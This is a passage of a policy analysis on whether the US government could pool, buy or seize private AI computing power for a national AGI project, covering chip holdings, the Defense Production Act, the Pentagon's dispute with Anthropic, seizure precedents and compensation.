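| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI |

The usage figures are medians from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and some are very uncertain. Google DeepMind's could be from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because Google does not disclose how it divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other products.

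A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore get its researchers, models and rental contracts, but hardly any chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of the original Colossus and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceXAI for up to $15 billion a year. Taking over Anthropic would still not give the government ownership of Colossus. If it took over SpaceXAI instead, it would own a machine that a rival lab is using.

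Pooling the compute used by all five labs in the table would give 3.5 times as much as OpenAI used, slightly less than OpenAI's fourfold growth in a single year. Adding the rest of the AI compute in the United States would raise the multiple to between five and seven. Berg and Ho's estimate of four to five times is therefore about right only if the pool includes a lot of hardware that no frontier lab uses.

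That gain will shrink if the labs keep absorbing the industry's capacity. Epoch AI gives the example of two leading labs that together start with 20% of world compute. If their compute quadrupled each year while the world total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. If a single company held half the country's compute, pooling could at most double what it had.

### Obstacles to pooling

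The chips are spread across many buildings. In September 2026 Epoch AI's data covered 86 sites, which together held only an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Colossus 2, the largest, has about a twentieth of the 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's estimate. Companies have reportedly trained some models, including Google's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, across several sites, but one company directed each effort. Linking dozens of data centers that belong to competitors would be considerably harder.

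The hardware also varies. Nvidia's chips make up just over 60% of total compute, according to Epoch AI, and most of the rest are chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves. Each family has its own software, and adapting to a different one can take a lot of work, as researchers found with AMD chips on Frontier. A sensible project would probably train on one family and use the others for experiments or for running finished models. That would avoid most of the engineering trouble but cut the largest possible training run by a third or more.

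Nearly all this hardware is already in use. OpenAI serves around a billion people, and about half its compute in 2025 went to running its products. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose the posts and advertisements people see, which brings in much of their income. Rental prices for AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026 even without a government buyer. Berg and Ho acknowledge leaving out such price effects. A 100-day run on every chip in the country would shut down most of its AI services for over three months, so a real project would have to use only a fraction of the pool.

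Extra chips would not shorten every stage of the work. Developers have to do test runs largely one after another, because they need the results of each to plan the next. Berg and Ho suggest that this is partly why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected, and the project they describe would attempt a far bigger jump. Tests could also use much of the pooled compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds that most research compute at the companies it examines goes to things other than the final run.

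Berg and Ho's other main worry is a war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. A war might persuade the government to start the project, but it could also stop Nvidia from supplying the chips. The government could not then make three years of purchases and would have to rely on chips already in the country. Commandeering would be most tempting in this situation, because private data centers would hold nearly all the available hardware.

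### Aschenbrenner's forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described a similar national effort a year before Berg and Ho. In Situational Awareness' *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, he expected companies to use revenue from their AI products to build larger clusters. The largest would have about a million H100-equivalents in 2026, 10 million in 2028 and 100 million in 2030. He thought the 2030 cluster would cost over a trillion dollars and might take "a national consortium", and that national security could lead the government to pool the country's resources. In his account, the government joins late in a build-out that private money has funded until then.

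His forecast for 2026 was very accurate. Colossus 2 passed a million H100-equivalents in the middle of the year, using almost exactly the one gigawatt he predicted. His figure for 2028 looks too high for a single site. Epoch AI expects the largest site at the start of that year to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, and no site it tracks is planned to exceed about 2.3 GW, compared with the 10 GW he forecast. A project on his 2028 scale would probably have to combine several companies' sites.

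Aschenbrenner also considered power the tightest constraint, whereas Berg and Ho thought chips would run short first. He allowed one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, and at that rate Berg and Ho's project would need 27 GW. With their estimate corrected to 18.5 GW, his view that power is the tightest constraint looks more plausible for a project on one site.

But he doubted that AGI would need anything so large and thought a cluster costing $100 billion or less would probably be enough. At Apollo's rate of spending, the government could pay for that in about five months without pooling anyone's hardware. It would still have to persuade Nvidia to deliver the chips ahead of other customers and find a site with enough power to run them.

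## Whether the government can take private computing power

The president could probably use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law, to order Nvidia to put the government ahead of its other customers. It is much less clear that this or any other law would let the president take over data centers that companies already run. The closest test came in early 2026, when the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic, but that dispute was about a model and its terms of use, and nobody tried to take any chips.

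### The Pentagon's threat to Anthropic

As Gottsegen reported in the Atlantic article *Hegseth Wants to Make an Example Out of Anthropic*, the military had been using Anthropic's model Claude for months under a $200 million contract. The contract ruled out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use" within 180 days, and Anthropic refused to drop its two restrictions.

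Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until that Friday. According to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026), the Pentagon threatened either to invoke the DPA to use the software anyway or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Semafor's *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* reports that defense officials called the restrictions unnecessary because the uses they barred were already illegal. Anthropic replied that AI could not yet match the judgment of trained troops, and that the safeguards for fully autonomous weapons did not exist.

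The Pentagon carried out the second threat. That Friday, while the two sides were still talking, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop working with Anthropic within six months, The Decoder reported. The formal designation followed on March 4. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and that Anthropic would challenge it in court. The lawsuit was under way by late March, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The White House was still considering a DPA order in early March, but blacklisting the company left the law's reach untested.

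Law professor Alan Rozenshtein gives the most detailed account of what the law would have allowed. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026), he argues that the answer depends on what the government demands. Supplying Claude without the contract terms might count as selling the same product on new conditions. Retraining Claude to remove its built-in limits looks much more like making a new product, which the DPA does not clearly require companies to do. Forced retraining might also violate the First Amendment by making a company express values it rejects.

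A demand for chips would avoid most of these problems. Computing time is much the same product whoever uses it, and a company that runs someone else's training job is not obviously expressing anything. The difficulty is that an AGI project would want most of a company's computing power for months, when other customers have already paid for it.

### From a contract to a seizure

| Legal act | What the government gets | Does it reach data centers? | What the owner is paid |
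|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Chips or computing time by agreement | Yes, if a company will sell | The agreed price |
| DPA priority order | First place in the queue | Probably, if the company already rents out chips | Its normal price |
| DPA allocation order | Capacity reserved or redirected | Plausibly, but almost untested | Its normal price for what the government orders, with any further claim left to the courts |
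| Temporary possession | The right to run the site for a time | Only under narrow statutes | Fair rent and some losses |
| Transfer of ownership | Legal title | Land and buildings, but chips would probably need a new law | Market value |

The government routinely uses priority orders, including for software and IT services. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company cannot charge more for a priority order than for a comparable private one. The company may reject an order for a service it does not supply, unless the department directs otherwise. A cloud company that rents clusters to AI labs would struggle to use that exception, though a company that keeps all its chips for its own products would have a better case.

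Allocation orders go further, because the DPA lets the president "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The Commerce Department's rules include a "set-aside", which makes a company reserve capacity for government orders it hasn't yet received. The government could use one to make a cloud company keep a whole cluster free for a training run. But Rozenshtein notes that the government has barely used the allocation power since the Korean War. The Supreme Court has also become skeptical of agencies that claim vast authority from vague wording, and it relied on that principle when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

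The law also requires the president to make two findings before controlling how a material is distributed in the civilian market. The material must be scarce and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips probably meet the first requirement, since their rental price has been rising. The second is harder to show for a project that would cause much of the disruption itself.

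A company that received such an order would probably obey under protest, because willful refusal is a crime, and ask a court to suspend the order, which a judge can sometimes do within days. But the government may never need to issue the order. Rozenshtein quotes James Baker, a former military appeals judge, who observes that potential authority can be enough leverage to get a result through consultation. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work while Anthropic was still refusing them.

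### Is the DPA in force?

Most of the DPA will expire on December 11, 2026, unless Congress renews it. The latest extension, set out in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the date from September 30. The president signed the stopgap funding bill containing the extension in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The powers are therefore still in force in early December.

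The DPA has lapsed at least twice in the last 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies cannot sign new priority contracts but can arguably place new orders under some existing ones, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. An AGI project that planned to rely on the DPA would be wise to sign a broad contract while the law was in force.

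Congress may also narrow the law. In April, a House committee voted 41–0 for a bill that would allow priority orders only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That would be a modest obstacle for an AGI project, because the president can declare a national emergency himself.

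### The steel mills and the laws that remain

In April 1952, President Truman expected a strike to halt steel production during the Korean War and ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills on the government's behalf. Eight weeks later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do this. The Court found that neither a statute nor his role as commander in chief authorised the seizure.

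Truman could have used Title II of the original DPA, which let the government take property needed for defense, but his lawyers considered its procedures too slow for the crisis. Congress let Title II lapse in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. The lapse would matter if a president seized data centers today, because later courts have treated Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the steel case as the standard test. Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an act and weakest when he acts against its will.

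Several other seizure laws survive, but none fits a data center well:

- The Selective Service Act lets the president order goods for the armed forces and take over a plant whose owner refuses to supply them. It covers "articles or materials", and computing time is more naturally a service.
- A military procurement law allows something similar when the country is at war or war is imminent. It applies to plants that can make weapons or other necessary military supplies.
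- The Communications Act lets the president take control of wire communication facilities during a war or threat of war. A data center depends on such facilities, but it is a stretch to say that it is one.
- Federal agencies can condemn land for public purposes. They can get title quickly by depositing the estimated price in court, but they need money from Congress, and the owner could argue that racks of chips are not part of the land.

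A war over Taiwan would make two of these laws easier to use. In peacetime, a president who wanted the government to own the hardware would probably need Congress to pass a new law.

### What the government would have to pay

The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. Courts normally set this at fair market value, measured by what the owner loses. Colossus 2's hardware cost about $32,500 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the 27 million H100-equivalents in Berg and Ho's pooled project would cost about $880 billion. Older chips would be worth less, but compensation could still be comparable to the $732 billion that Berg and Ho's Apollo-sized budget would provide over three years.

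Temporary possession would be cheaper. At the rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, seizing the same machines for 100 days might cost the government up to about $4 billion. The owner could claim more if its customers left for good. The army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years during the Second World War, and the Supreme Court held in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that the company could claim for the loss of its customer routes as well as for rent.

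Customers have much weaker rights. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a buyer lost a valuable steel contract because the government had requisitioned the mill's whole output for a year. The Court awarded the buyer nothing. The DPA also protects a company from damages when it breaks other contracts to obey an order. That protection seems to be one of the few DPA provisions that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A lab that rents its chips, as Anthropic and OpenAI mostly do, could therefore lose them if the government issued an order to the chips' owner, and be unable to recover damages from either the government or the owner.

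### Speed, and the people who run the machines

Since compulsion saves little money, the main argument for it is speed. There is no unused stock of chips comparable to the companies' clusters. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former engineer at a frontier lab, estimates that new chip orders take months or years to fill, while a lab could put seized capacity to work within weeks, provided it is able to get the hardware running.

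That condition matters because a cluster depends on people who know its network, its cooling and its many faults, and on software written for its particular chips. The government could leave the existing managers in place, as Truman did, but it could not make their staff stay. The DPA's priority powers explicitly exclude employment contracts.

jhallard expects the damage to start before anyone resigns. In an imagined escalation against one lab, employees work shorter hours and write more defensive paperwork, then a few senior researchers leave and investors lose confidence. The government ends up controlling a lab that is no longer at the frontier. This is a thought experiment, and it concerns a lab forced to change its own model. Data center technicians might care much less about whose model they are training. But an AGI project would need researchers too, and many of the best ones can afford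 to quit.

Forcing a company to hand over computing power could also be slower than it looks if the legal basis is weak. A federal judge blocked the steel seizure within three weeks, although a higher court let it continue until the final ruling. The government would avoid that risk by buying from a willing seller, and SpaceXAI's deal with Anthropic suggests that at least one company will part with a frontier cluster for the right price.

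### Buying a public cloud through the DPA

The government can also use the DPA to buy AI chips, without taking machines that companies already have. *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using it to build a government-owned cloud. The paper comes from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the group behind the "public AI" proposal. Title III of the Act would let the president buy the chips as a resource essential to national defense, and a Title I order would require the chipmaker to fill the government's order first.

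This is legally the easiest of the routes that use the DPA, but the fund that pays for such purchases has very little money. It can carry over no more than $750 million beyond the current year's appropriation, about 2% of the cost of Colossus 2's hardware. Purchases above $50 million also need an act of Congress, although the president can waive this requirement in an emergency or to prevent a severe shortfall. Dodge calculates that the fund could buy thousands of H100s, which would be useful to academic researchers but far too few for a frontier training run.

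Congress could change that. The House bill would raise the fund's limit to $2 billion, and the Pentagon has requested about $30.4 billion for DPA spending in fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service. Even the full request would buy only 85% of Colossus 2, and most of it is for other purposes, such as chemicals, minerals and munitions.

The administration already spends DPA money on energy. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $1 billion in funding that has gone to coal plants, a gas pipeline and power lines. One grant of up to $50 million supports 290 megawatts of new transmission capacity, about as much power as the original Colossus uses. Grants like this could help power a single large site.

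### Taking over labs that fail

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors abandon them. Public research laboratories would then develop new models, and local or regional bodies would run the computing like an electric utility. Schneier and Sanders argue that the models would serve the public instead of shareholders, and that a single public effort would waste less on competing training runs.

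Neither company has failed. Since both rent nearly all their chips, the utility Schneier and Sanders propose would have to acquire data centers from Microsoft, Amazon and others, which might be financially healthy companies. A general crash would make chips cheap, and the government could then buy them without compelling anyone to sell. But the proposal is hardly a plan for a government AGI project, since Schneier and Sanders consider replacing humans with AGI a fanciful and antisocial goal.

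### Control without ownership

Some analysts expect the government to get most of what it wants without taking anything over. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026) predicts a gradual escalation from reporting rules and model tests to government approval of risky releases, then to classified development and priority access to hardware. The companies would stay private but operate much like defense contractors. Full nationalization would be a last resort, partly because it would cause legal disputes over pay, intellectual property and the Constitution.

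On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on July 1. According to The Cairo Review, officials believed that someone had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Fable 5, while Anthropic maintained that the problem was limited. An executive order that June had disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

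The government did this without owning any shares or chips. However, an export control can only stop a company from supplying something, not make it train a model for the state. Smaller measures may well be enough for a government that wants to supervise AI or use it first, but one that wants to train its own model still needs a very large cluster for months. Only the last stage in The Cairo Review's sequence, where the government directs computing capacity, would provide that.

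Some people in the industry think a takeover is closer than this suggests. Fortune (2026) quoted Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, as saying in June that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. Karp was urging other executives to take the threat seriously, so he had reason to put it strongly.

### Are the existing sites safe enough?

Gladstone AI, a company that advises the US government on AI security, raised a different objection in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). It argued that existing AI data centers are very vulnerable to Chinese espionage, and that a cheap attack on the right equipment could disable one for months. Many of their components also come from China. If that is right, the government could not trust a seized data center with its most sensitive model.

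Guards and better network security would fix some of this fairly quickly. Replacing suspect components or shielding a building against electronic eavesdropping would take much longer, and would use up the time the seizure was meant to save. The government could instead move the chips to a secure site, but that site would need hundreds of megawatts of power and a new cooling system. The security objection is therefore strongest against taking over whole data centers, and much weaker against a priority order for new chips, which the government could install in a building designed to protect them.
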